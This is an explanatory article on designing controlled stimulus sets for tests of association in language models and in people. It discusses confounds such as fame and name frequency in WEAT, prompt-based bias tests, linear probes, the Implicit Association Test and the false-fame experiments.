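# Designing controlled stimulus sets to separate confounded concepts in tests of language model associations

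## What does it mean for an association to attach to a concept?

Language models learn from text that links some groups of people with particular things, such as women with weddings, men with offices, and some ethnic groups with crime. To test whether a model has learned these links, researchers give it names or words that stand for social groups and record what it connects them with. Results from names are hard to interpret because a name can suggest age, ethnicity and class as well as gender. It may also belong to someone well known, or appear in text a thousand times more often than another name on the list. A controlled stimulus set is a collection of names, words and prompts chosen so that a tester can trace a result to one of these properties and rule out the others.

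Suppose a tester shows a language model pairs of full names and asks which person in each pair should get a lifetime achievement award. Each pair contains the name of a man from a list that includes Isaac Newton, Charles Darwin and Winston Churchill, and the name of a woman with no public life. The model picks the man in 85 of 100 pairs, and the tester wants to report that the model links men with achievement.

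Gender may indeed be the reason. Or the model may favour people whose achievements its training text describes, and the men on this list happen to be famous. Or it may lean towards names that occur often in that text, whoever bears them. Gender, fame and frequency all account for the 85 pairs equally well. They disagree about names that the tester left out:

| Name added to the test | Favoured if gender drives the choice? | Favoured if fame does? | Favoured if frequency does? |
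|---|---|---|---|
| A famous woman, such as Marie Curie | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unknown man with a very common name | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unknown man with a rare name | Yes | No | No |

Testing Marie Curie's name could provide evidence against the gender explanation, but it could not separate fame from frequency, since people write a great deal about the famous. An unknown man with a common name can separate the two, because thousands of unrelated men share his name and none of them need be well known. The explanations may also combine. A model's association might depend a little on gender and a lot on fame, in which case the answers are matters of degree. Psychologists debated a human version of this question in the 1990s, in experiments on which names people mistake for famous ones.

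### What an item brings with it

An *association* is a systematic tendency to link one thing with another, whether in a model's outputs, its internal states or a person's responses. An *item*, which psychologists also call a stimulus, is a single name, word or sentence used in a test to represent a concept. The *target concept* is the one the tester wants the item to represent. In the award test, "Charles Darwin" is an item and being male is the target concept. A *confound* is another property that differs between the groups of items and could produce the same result. If the women on the list were as famous as the men, fame might still affect the model's choices, but it would no longer be a confound because it would not differ between the groups.

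No item is a pure instance of its concept. A male name, for example, also carries traces of the decade its bearer was born in and his parents' background. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, estimated several of these traces together. They gave five small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about a 20th high school reunion, and asked which of two first names fitted best. The names came from the most popular American baby names of the 1980s and the 2010s, and the models produced 300,000 answers. In the fitted estimates, all five models favoured female names and popular names, four favoured names of the older generation, and three favoured names more typical of white Americans. Swapping a male name for a female one can easily change the name's popularity and the age it suggests as well. The largest influence was the order of the names. Depending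 on the model, the odds favoured whichever name came first by between 2.5 and 22 to one.

The obvious remedy is to use more items, and it does help with one kind of trouble. Write the score of each name in the award test as

$$y = \beta G + \gamma F + e$$

where $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $F$ is the person's fame on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to that one name. The difference between the average man and the average woman on the lists is then

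$$\beta + \gamma(\bar F_{men} - \bar F_{women}) + (\bar e_{men} - \bar e_{women}).$$

Adding names shrinks the last term because individual peculiarities average out, but it doesn't change the middle term as long as the new men are as famous as the old ones.

Suppose gender has no effect ($\beta = 0$), $\gamma$ is 0.5, and average fame is 0.9 for the men and 0.1 for the women. The expected difference is then 0.4, all of it due to fame. If the peculiarities have a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with 8 names on each side has a standard error of 0.25, and a cautious tester would call the result inconclusive. With 200 names on each side, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the same difference is eight standard errors from zero, so the longer lists make the tester much more confident in a gender effect that does not exist.

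### The Implicit Association Test

Several widely used tests of association in language models descend from a test for people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces, and does the same for male and female names. Mixing the two tasks is easy. The person then reverses the rule for names only, saying "hello" to female names and "goodbye" to male names. Each task is still easy alone, but mixing them is now slow and leads to many mistakes. The slowdown measures how strongly the person links male names with male faces and female names with female faces.

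Their race version put the same idea on a keyboard, in five steps:

1. The participant sorts first names, pressing a left key for names that Americans recognise as Black (Latonya, Ebony) and a right key for names they recognise as White (Meredith, Heather).
2. The participant sorts words, pressing left for pleasant ones (lucky, honor) and right for unpleasant ones (poison, grief).
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now serves for Black names and pleasant words, the right key for White names and unpleasant words.
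4. The participant sorts names alone again with the sides swapped, White on the left and Black on the right.
5. Names and words alternate once more, with White names and pleasant words on the left and Black names and unpleasant words on the right.

The score compares a person's speed in the two mixed tasks, steps 3 and 5. Someone who is faster at step 5 counts as associating White names with pleasantness more strongly than Black names. The standard form today splits each mixed task into two blocks, for seven blocks in all. Its score, called *D*, scales the difference in speed by how much the person's response times vary.

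The score from this procedure is relative, so a person could get the same score by liking one group, disliking the other, or both. Participants also only have to press the correct key, however they work out which one it is. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every Asian person shown is a man and every African person is a woman. Participants can then sort by gender and ignore race, and the "race" score may reflect what they associate with men and women. The paper recommends that the two groups differ in one primary feature, or in one set of closely correlated features. Allowing correlated features is a considerable concession, because a first name has a set of them.

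### Distances between word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the IAT to these vectors as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT measures association by cosine similarity instead of response speed. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

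The test needs two groups of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two groups of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. Each target word $w$ first gets a score of its own:

$$s(w,A,B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that $w$ lies closer on average to the words in $A$. The effect size, as it appears in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the sample standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

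$$d = \frac{\underset{x \in X}{\text{mean}}\,s(x,A,B) - \underset{y \in Y}{\text{mean}}\,s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w \in X \cup Y}{\text{std-dev}}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is a toy version with two male names, two female names and invented similarities:

| Name | prize | medal | kitchen | laundry | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Robert | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
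| Muriel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| Enid | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 |

The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.155, so $d$ is about 1.6, which is very large given that the effect size cannot exceed 2. But James and Robert are also much more common names than Muriel and Enid. If the groups were relabeled "common names" and "rare names", every number in the calculation would stay the same. The tester introduces gender only when writing up the result. This is a practical concern because name frequency can produce WEAT scores by itself, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*.

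Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan took their word lists from published psychology experiments. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in people in the original Implicit Association Test (IAT). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41, compared with 1.17 in people. These effect sizes are not directly comparable, because an IAT result varies from person to person, while a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) result varies only from word to word. Several African American names were too rare in the text to use, so the researchers dropped them and removed an equal number of European American names at random, which kept the lists the same length but did not match the remaining names for frequency.

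### Choices in response to a prompt

Companies often keep their models' vectors private and train the models not to voice prejudice. GPT-4, for example, chose "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous questions in one standard bias benchmark. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two tests that need only a prompt and the model's answer.

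Their Word Association Test gives the model two labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and tells it to write one of the labels after each word. The score adds up two proportions, the share of wedding-type words that went to Julia and the share of office-type words that went to Ben, and subtracts 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one GPT-4 answer about school subjects, with "girl" and "boy" as the labels, five of the seven humanities went to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each label received, while its worked examples divide by the length of each word list. The two can differ: where the paper's example arrives at 0.29, the printed formula would give 0.35 with seven words of each kind.)

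The Relative Decision Test uses the same material in a short story. The model invents profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggests which workshop each should lead. A stereotypical assignment counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so an unbiased model averages 0.5. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The bias was weaker when the researchers described one person at a time and asked for a yes or no.

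Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 different prompts on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The Word Association Test and the decision test each found bias on 19 of the 21, though not the same 19. Within GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional point on the association score. This is good evidence that the association score reflects more than a quirk of word lists, but weaker evidence about what causes the bias, because the decisions were deliberately matched in content to the association test. If the name Ben has some advantage unrelated to Ben being a man, it would affect both tasks.

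The race results depended heavily on the choice of items. The word "black" drew strong associations with negative words, guilt and weapons. Names of African origin drew weaker ones, although both were supposed to stand for race. "Black" is also a colour and a common metaphor for bad things, so a test built on it measures those associations too. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, encountered a similar problem when they repeated fifteen of the tests on newer models. Letting the models reason before answering cut the average score from 0.49 to 0.30, though the drop was significant only for the GPT and Claude models. The score on the skin-tone test barely changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because "dark" and "light" have strong meanings outside race, which is plausible, though they proposed it after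 seeing the result.

They also ran the test with no social groups in it. The labels were words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near good or bad things in ordinary text. For example, "restore" tends to come before peace and health, and "cause" before damage and illness. When the models answered without reasoning, as a group they still matched words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. So a positive score on this kind of test does not by itself show that a social concept is involved.

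### Reading a model's internal states

With access to a model's internals, a tester can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and output, instead of its answers. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier. The tester records the activations for a set of names labelled male or female, then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the male names and low for the female ones. If the sum also separates names that the tester held back, the activations contain information that tracks the labels. With the list from the award test, that information might track fame just as well, and the probe's accuracy would be the same.

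### A claim about names and a claim about gender

All of these methods can support the claim that a model treats one list of names differently from another. The claim that it does so *because of gender* is stronger. It means that the response would change if gender changed while fame, frequency and the rest stayed the same.

In a well-known field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the applicants' names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. Since only the names varied, they caused the difference. But varying the names alone cannot show what about the names employers responded to, whether race, social class or unfamiliarity.

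For some purposes, a claim about names is enough. A company checking its own résumé-screening tool wants to know whether applicants called Lakisha rank below equally qualified applicants called Emily. If they do, applicants called Lakisha lose interviews whatever the mechanism, and the company has something to fix. The company does need a list of names that resembles its real applicants, which excludes famous names such as Isaac Newton.

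Researchers need the claim about gender when they go beyond the names on the list, for example to predict what the model will do with other names. If fame drove the award result, the preference for men may disappear among job applicants nobody has heard of. The claim also matters for choosing a repair, because balancing the men and women in the training text may do little about a preference for frequent names. Similarly, a researcher who finds a "gender direction" with a probe and deletes it from the activations has to know that it encodes gender. Otherwise, the deletion may leave the bias in place and remove the model's information about who is famous.

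## Did people link fame to men, or match the names they had been shown?

People sometimes mistake a name for a famous one because they have seen it before and forgotten where. *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989) describes experiments designed to produce this error. In them, 64 students read aloud a list of famous and nonfamous names, then saw some of these mixed with new names and judged which ones belonged to famous people. The famous names were moderately famous, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, and the nonfamous ones included Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. Students called a nonfamous name famous 25% of the time if they had read it earlier, and 13% or 14% of the time if they had not.

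Half of the students had also been listening for runs of three odd digits in a stream of numbers while they read. Because of this distraction, they later recognised only 43% of the names on the list, compared with 65% for the students who had only read. But they made the fame error just as often. Evidently, a name can still feel familiar after people forget where they saw it, and they then take that familiarity as a sign of fame. Psychologists call this the false-fame effect.

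Banaji and Greenwald (1995), in *Implicit Gender Stereotyping in Judgments of Fame*, used the effect to look for a stereotype. Their participants pronounced 72 names, and a day or two later judged the fame of those names and 72 new ones. Half of the names were famous and half were male. The researchers made the nonfamous names by joining male or female first names to common surnames, as in Peter Walker and Susan Walker. The famous names belonged to actors, musicians and writers, such as Dave Brubeck and Gladys Knight, whom most but not all undergraduates could be expected to know.

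In all four experiments, participants used a lower threshold for judging a familiar name famous when the name was male. Banaji and Greenwald concluded that people hold an implicit stereotype linking men with fame. In two of the experiments, the researchers also asked participants directly about sexism and stereotypes, and the answers did not correlate with the bias.

### Sensitivity and criterion

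The phrase "a lower bar" comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Suppose every name feels familiar to some degree. The familiarity values for nonfamous names form a bell curve, and those for famous names form a second, overlapping one higher on the scale. A person picks a threshold, called the *criterion*, and answers "famous" to every name above it. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

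Both can be worked out from two percentages. In one version of the experiment, with 49 students and a delay of 48 hours, participants called 8% of the nonfamous male names they had seen before famous. On a bell curve, 8% of values lie more than 1.41 standard deviations above the centre, so that is where the threshold was. They also called 78% of the famous male names they had seen before famous, which puts the same threshold 0.77 below the centre of the famous curve. The centres are therefore 1.41 + 0.77 = 2.18 apart. The same sums for all four groups of names give:

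| Names | Famous names called famous | Nonfamous names called famous | Sensitivity | Threshold | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, seen before | 78% | 8% | 2.18 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Female, seen before | 64% | 4% | 2.11 | 1.75 | 4.3 |
| Male, new | 73% | 3% | 2.49 | 1.88 | 4.9 |
| Female, new | 61% | 3% | 2.16 | 1.88 | 5.6 |

The last column expresses the criterion as a ratio, the form used in the original analysis. It gives how many times likelier a name at the threshold is to turn up among the famous than among the nonfamous. A male name seen before passed as famous once the evidence was about 2 to 1, while a female name needed more than 4 to 1. For new names the gap was small. (These figures come from group averages. Calculating person by person, as the researchers did, gives somewhat different values.)

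The effect was modest. Each participant had already seen 18 nonfamous names of each gender, and on average mistook about 1.4 of the men's names and 0.7 of the women's names for famous ones.

### A separate argument about the unconscious

In the first published challenge, *Unconscious Gender Bias in Fame Judgments?*, Buchner and Wippich (1996) accepted that the bias was real and asked whether it was unconscious. They told one group of participants that any name they remembered from the day before was famous, and told another group that any such name was not. Someone in the second group who remembers reading "Valerie Marsh" should say she is not famous, so if anyone in that group calls her famous, conscious memory cannot be the reason.

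The difficulty is that people also guess. Here is an invented example. Participants in the second group remember half of the old nonfamous names and reject them, and they call 20% of the men and 15% of the women famous. Those errors all come from the half they forgot, so they amount to 40% of the forgotten men and 30% of the forgotten women. This looks like a stronger unconscious influence for men. But suppose the same people also call 25% of new nonfamous men famous and 12.5% of new nonfamous women, simply by guessing. Then an unconscious influence on 20% of forgotten names, whatever their gender, is enough to produce both figures:

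$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125 = 0.30$$

Buchner and Wippich found an unconscious gender bias when they analyzed their data with an older model that did not account for guessing. The bias disappeared once they included guessing in the model. They also found that alerting participants to the gender of the names did not reduce the bias.

Draine, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) replied in *Modeling Unconscious Gender Bias in Fame Judgments* that they had never expected old male names to *feel* more familiar than old female ones. They claimed that people interpret the same feeling differently, as fame for a man's name and as something else for a woman's. The model with guessing could not represent this because it assumed that people would always call a name famous if it felt familiar but they did not remember it. A participant might reasonably think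 that "Jane Smith" just sounds common. The model also forced the guessing rate to be equal for old and new names, although the original study found a gender gap only for old names. These are fair objections to the model, but they do not show that the bias was unconscious, and Draine and colleagues conceded that the original evidence on that point was not conclusive.

This exchange gives no evidence about whether the bias was due to gender or to the choice of names. People can apply a stereotype knowingly or pick up a pattern in a list without noticing.

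### The famous men were better known

A later objection concerned the choice of names, and the table already contains evidence for it. Participants called 3% of the new nonfamous names famous for men and women alike, so they were no more willing to call an unknown man famous than an unknown woman. But they recognised 73% of the new famous men and only 61% of the new famous women, most likely because the famous men were better known.

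The researchers had controlled the nonfamous names well. Peter Walker and Susan Walker, for example, share a surname and neither is famous. Famous people are harder to match, because someone like Dave Brubeck has no female counterpart. The bias concerned mistakes about nonfamous names, but the famous names could still affect it because participants saw all the names together. If the men on the list seem more famous overall, a participant who half-recognises Peter Walker has some reason to think that he is famous too.

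Buchner and two co-workers tested this explanation in two further experiments, which varied how well known the famous men and women on the study list were. When the men were better known, the usual bias appeared. When the men and women were equally famous, it disappeared, and when the women were better known, it reversed. The researchers concluded that participants divide their "famous" answers between men and women to match the relative fame of the men and women on the study list.

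Fame judgments depend on the number of famous people as well as how famous they are. Mecklenbräuker, Buchner and Mehl (2004), in *On the bounded rationality of gender stereotyping in fame judgments*, found a bias towards men when the relevant pool of famous names contained more men, and towards women when it contained more women. They attribute this to cognitive availability, roughly how easily examples come to mind, and argue that a gender stereotype cannot explain it.

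Signal detection theory shows why someone would behave like this. If a proportion $p$ of the names in a group are famous, a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should require evidence of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

before answering "famous". If 40% of the men on a list are famous and 25% of the women, the best thresholds are 1.5 for men and 3 for women. A lower criterion for men is then simply good guessing, and measuring the criterion cannot reveal whether the person learned the proportions from the list or brought them from outside.

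The first session of the original experiment used 36 men's names and 36 women's names, and 18 of each were famous. But participants who know 73% of the famous men and 61% of the famous women will notice about 13 famous men and 11 famous women. With those counts, the optimal thresholds would be about 1.8 for men and 2.3 for women. The participants' thresholds for names they had seen before were much further apart, at 2.0 for men and 4.3 for women. This calculation is rough, since people do not guess optimally and a very famous man may count for more than a barely famous one. But it suggests that the difference in how many famous men and women participants recognized was too small to produce the whole effect by itself.

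The matching explanation also has difficulty accounting for the results with new names. Someone who thinks the men on a list are more often famous should favour all the men, including those who appear for the first time. Buchner and Wippich's participants did this, as Draine and colleagues point out, and the male advantage was especially clear for new nonfamous names. The 49 students in the earlier experiment did not, but they called so few new nonfamous names famous, about one in 33, that a small difference would have been hard to see.

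### What the reversal proves

If a result disappears when a confound is removed, critics can say the new experiment was too small or too noisy to find it. A reversal is much harder to dismiss this way, because the experiment has clearly detected something. It also rules out the idea that people always favour men, whatever names they see.

But a reversal is compatible with a stereotype that still has some effect. Suppose a lifelong link between men and fame adds 2 percentage points to the men's rate of false fame, and that the list can add or subtract 6:

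| Famous names on the list | Effect of the stereotype | Effect of the list | Total male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men better known | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| Equally well known | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Women better known | +2 | −6 | −4 |

The bias reverses in the last row even though the stereotype is present throughout. To find the stereotype, one has to look at the middle row, where the list favours neither side. The reversal establishes that the list has a large effect, and the case against a stereotype depends on the condition with equal fame. That condition produced no bias, but an experiment that can easily detect a gap of 8 points may well miss one of 2. (Varying fame separately from gender, as a crossed design does, is what makes the three rows possible.)

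In follow-up experiments, the original researchers found a lower criterion for men even where participants were equally sensitive to male and female fame, which they took to mean that the famous men and women were equally well known. This finding conflicts directly with the later result. Choosing equally famous names beforehand is the stronger method, because failing to find a difference in sensitivity afterwards might just mean that the difference was too small to detect. The bias also changed when the later experiments varied its supposed cause. This is good reason to believe that the list produced most of the effect, though the evidence that it produced all of it is weaker.

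### Tracking proportions and holding a stereotype

More men than women are famous, and people know it. If participants relied only on that knowledge, whether they were stereotyping depends on the definition. Banaji and Greenwald counted any use of a belief about a group to judge one of its members as stereotyping, even if the belief is true. By that definition, someone who is unsure about Peter Walker but judges him famous because most famous people are men is stereotyping, and so is someone who does it because most of the famous people on the list were men.

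Banaji and Bhaskar (2000), in *Implicit Stereotypes and Memory*, defend this view. They argue that a correct belief about the two groups led participants to apply different standards to individuals who were equally undeserving of fame. They reject the claim that this is rational, partly because they think it confuses "some members of the group" with "all members". That argument is weak, because a person who lowers a threshold for men is judging probability and need not think that all men are famous. Their argument about the harm mistakes cause is better. Rejecting a good computer because its manufacturer is unreliable does the buyer little harm, but identifying an innocent person as a criminal does serious harm. How far a person should rely on proportions depends on how much a mistake harms the person being judged, and a mistake about fame usually does little harm.

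They also describe experiments in which participants saw names typical of Black and white American men and were told that some might be familiar from the media as the names of criminals. None of the names belonged to criminals, but on average participants "remembered" 1.7 times as many criminals with Black names as with white names. The list could not have supplied this proportion, so participants must have brought the association with them, though these names may signal other things besides race.

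Another way to tell a flexible estimate from a fixed association is to give people facts that make the proportions irrelevant. Cao and Banaji, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, introduced 574 participants to Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. On an IAT, participants linked Jonathan with "doctor" by an average score of 0.43. Some of them then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. They could report this when asked, but their IAT scores still favoured Jonathan by 0.20. Some of that drop was due to practice, since scores also fell, to 0.30, among people who learned only where the two had been on holiday. When both people in the story were men, the IAT scores matched the facts.

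Someone who was only estimating probabilities would have stopped using the proportions on learning who the doctor was, but the association between men and medicine persisted. In the fame experiments, by contrast, a single list of names could reverse the bias. Participants in those experiments did judge individuals by their gender, which is stereotyping in Banaji and Greenwald's sense. But the experiments are poor evidence that people keep associating men with fame from one situation to the next.

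## Which stimulus problems did critics of the Implicit Association Test find?

Like critics of the fame experiments, critics of the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) blamed the choice of names. Most participants sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. But Latoya and Tyrone are rarer names in the United States than Wendy and Brandon, and people tend to like things more the more often they encounter them, so participants may simply have preferred names they knew. Dasgupta, McGhee and colleagues (2000) write in *Automatic Preference for White Americans* that someone raised this argument whenever they presented their race data.

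### Familiar names

Ottaway, Hayden and Oakes tested the argument in a 2001 study. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the study matched White, Black and Hispanic names on how familiar people said they were and how often they occurred. White participants still favoured the White names over both other groups.

Dasgupta and colleagues first measured how familiar 75 students, 35 of them white, were with the White and Black names. The students saw eight White names mixed with invented ones such as Lesir and Lucena, and pressed a key to show whether they knew each name. They did the same with eight Black names. Responses averaged 711 milliseconds with a 3% error rate in the task with White names, and 928 milliseconds with an 18% error rate in the task with Black names. The critics were right that participants knew the White names better.

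The students then took two race IATs, one with the names and one with photographs of people from a university's web page. They were faster on average when White shared a key with pleasant, by 140 milliseconds with the names and 81 milliseconds with the photographs. No student could be expected to know any of the faces, so familiarity with particular items is a poor explanation for the 81-millisecond difference.

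Familiarity may not explain the other 59 milliseconds, because photographs differ from names in several ways. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people process pictures more easily, that switching between pictures and words may weaken the effect, and that the smiling, well-dressed people in the photographs may have brought successful Black professionals to mind. In *The First Ontological Challenge to the IAT*, a later account of the work, Dasgupta, Greenwald and Banaji acknowledged that distinctively Black first names may also be more common in poorer communities. The names could therefore have measured attitudes to class as well as race.

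The researchers also estimated how large the name effect would be in someone who knew both sets of names equally well. They fitted a straight line relating each student's IAT effect to that student's advantage in recognising White names. Where that advantage was zero, the line gave an effect of 92 milliseconds. By this estimate, familiarity would account for about a third of the original 140-millisecond effect.

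This estimate reaches to the very edge of the data. The average head start was 217 milliseconds, and the published test of that difference implies that individual head starts had a standard deviation of roughly 110. Zero is then almost two standard deviations below the average, where a bell curve would put only about two of the 75 students. So the figure of 92 depends mostly on students who knew the White names much better, and on the assumption that the line stays straight. Its margin of error is also wide, from about 24 to 160 milliseconds. At the bottom of that range, familiarity explains most of the effect, and at the top it explains none. (These are approximations, because the researchers analysed the logarithms of the times.)

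The line is also based on comparisons between students, and students who know Black names well may differ in other ways. If they also have more Black friends and like Black people more, the slope partly reflects attitude rather than familiarity, and the estimate is too low. Measuring familiarity imprecisely would make the estimate too high, because noise flattens the line. The photographs are stronger evidence than the 92-millisecond estimate is that familiarity does not explain the whole effect.

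In an unpublished follow-up, the same team varied the frequency of the names across four IATs, using counts from the internet and the 1990 census. The preference for White names was stronger when the Black and White names were equally frequent than when the White names were common and the Black names rare. This contradicts the familiarity explanation, but it is also hard to reconcile with the team's own finding that the effect grew with the White names' advantage in familiarity. One possible reason is that replacing names to match their frequency also changes other properties, such as how strongly the names suggest a race.

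None of these controls removes familiarity with a *group*. A student who grew up among white people may find white faces more familiar, even those of strangers. Dasgupta, Greenwald and Banaji say that their research did not address this. They point out that women, who live alongside men, still show much more negative attitudes to men than to women on IATs, so living among a group does not guarantee a preference for it.

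### Categories that stand out

A more radical objection was that the IAT can produce an effect even when the categories have no association. Rothermund and Wentura (2001) made this objection in *Figure-Ground Asymmetries in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*. They observed that a person can sort things into two categories by looking for only one of them. For example, someone sorting names into old-fashioned and modern can watch for the old-fashioned ones and classify the rest as modern. They call the category a person watches for the *figure* and the other the *ground*.

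People tend to watch for whichever category stands out more, a property psychologists call salience. Unfamiliar and unpleasant things both stand out. Suppose that in a race IAT, Black names stand out more than White names, and unpleasant words more than pleasant ones. When Black names and unpleasant words share a key, the participant can press it for anything that stands out and the other key for everything else. When they are on different keys, this doesn't work, and the participant has to work out each time whether the item is a name or a word. The participant would therefore be faster in the first arrangement even without associating Black people with anything unpleasant.

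Rothermund and Wentura tested whether differences in how much categories stand out could produce an IAT effect. They kept the names in an age IAT but replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with neutral words and meaningless strings of letters. The strings stand out but have no obvious connection with old age or youth. Sixteen participants still found one pairing reliably easier than the other. Eight others first searched for young names, a task meant to make the young category stand out, and their IAT effect then ran in the opposite direction to the usual one.

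Those samples were tiny, but the two psychologists then ran four series of experiments, reported in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004). Two of the series used neutral categories that differed in salience. In another, they changed which category stood out while keeping the associations constant, and in the last, they changed how pleasant the categories were while keeping salience constant. The IAT effects depended on salience in all four. They also corresponded to a separate measure of salience, based on how people searched displays of words. Changing one property while keeping the other constant is a much better way to separate their effects than measuring both and looking for a correlation.

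Greenwald, Nosek and colleagues replied in *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test* (2005). They agreed that salience could affect the IAT but thought it mattered less than what the categories mean. Part of the disagreement was over the word "association". Greenwald and colleagues called two things associated if they share a feature, as male names and male faces do. Rothermund and Wentura had used the word only for links in memory that make one idea activate another. In their rejoinder, *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Account of the Implicit Association Test*, Rothermund, Wentura and De Houwer argued that one can always find some feature that two categories share, so under the broader definition any IAT effect would count as evidence of an association and no result could count against it.

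The reply also included an experiment on flowers and insects, in which 30 students saw one of the two categories in bright red. If salience drives the effect, red flowers should go more easily with unpleasant words, and the usual preference for flowers should shrink or reverse. But the preference was 384 milliseconds when the insects were red and 440 when the flowers were red, so it neither shrank nor reversed. The rejoinder argued that participants could ignore the colour, which was irrelevant to their task, and that insects stand out from flowers anyway.

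The experiment tested so few students that it cannot rule out a shift of up to about 110 milliseconds in the direction that salience predicts, which is as large as the average race effect in Dasgupta and colleagues' study. But the preference for flowers did not come close to reversing, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that visual prominence is not the main cause of this very large effect. This is not evidence that salience is unimportant in smaller effects.

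Greenwald, Nosek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mierke and Klauer with coloured shapes. When every red shape was small and every blue one large, participants responded faster if "red" shared a key with "small". When the sizes were swapped, the effect reversed. Salience cannot easily explain this, because red stands out from blue equally in both versions. The result should also worry anyone who chooses test items, because few people already link red to smallness and the experimenters created the effect entirely through the shapes they showed.

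The defenders' broadest argument was that IAT scores behave as measures of attitudes should. For example, vegetarians and meat-eaters score differently, and across 81 studies the scores correlated with self-reported attitudes at 0.24 on average. Rothermund and colleagues replied that people see more of what they like, so the categories that stand out to them will also vary with their attitudes. In their experiments, IATs that replaced the original attributes with words and nonwords also correlated with people's descriptions of themselves. They recommended routinely running such an association-free version alongside the ordinary one. This is a good proposal because an effect that survives when the attributes are neutral cannot be due to how pleasant the original attributes were.

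Later researchers tried to measure the two influences separately. Kinoshita and Peek-O'Leary, in *Two bases of the compatibility effect*, applied manipulations like those of Rothermund and Wentura to a flower IAT and a number IAT. The two tests responded differently, which suggests that one kind of IAT effect comes from pleasantness and another from familiarity. *A test of the salience asymmetry interpretation of the alcohol-IAT* examines why drinkers get negative scores even though they say they like alcohol. Changing the categories' familiarity shifted the scores in the direction that the salience account predicts.

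Chang and Mitchell proposed in *Processing fluency as a predictor of salience asymmetries* that how easily people process a category is the best guide to its salience. *Discriminating between the Effects of Valence and Salience* (2011) describes six experiments testing a "split IAT" designed to separate salience from pleasantness. In the standard test, the category that people sorted more easily was easier to pair with pleasant words, other things being equal. In the split test, it was easier to pair with the more salient attribute category, regardless of pleasantness. The researchers inferred that the easier category stands out more, whereas Rothermund and Wentura had supposed that the less familiar one does. The mechanism remains disputed, but on either account people may appear to dislike a group because its items are harder to sort.

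### Items and labels

During an IAT, the category labels stay on the screen, and participants sort every item under one of them. The labels can matter more than the items. Rothermund and Wentura describe a study by Neumann in which German participants sorted photographs of Black and white people. An effect appeared when the labels were "German" and "foreign", but not when the same photographs were sorted under "white" and "black". De Houwer gave British participants the labels "British" and "foreign" and names of both admired and disliked people, including Princess Diana, Margaret Thatcher, Albert Einstein and Augusto Pinochet. The preference for "British" did not depend on whether the individuals were likeable, though with 28 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference.

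The items chosen to represent a category can change an IAT's result if their associations are strong enough. Govan and Williams used nettles, skunkweed and poison ivy as the flowers and butterflies, grasshoppers and fireflies as the insects, and got different results than with typical flowers and insects. In a race IAT, using admired Black people such as Michael Jordan and disliked white people such as the bomber Timothy McVeigh significantly reduced the preference for white people.

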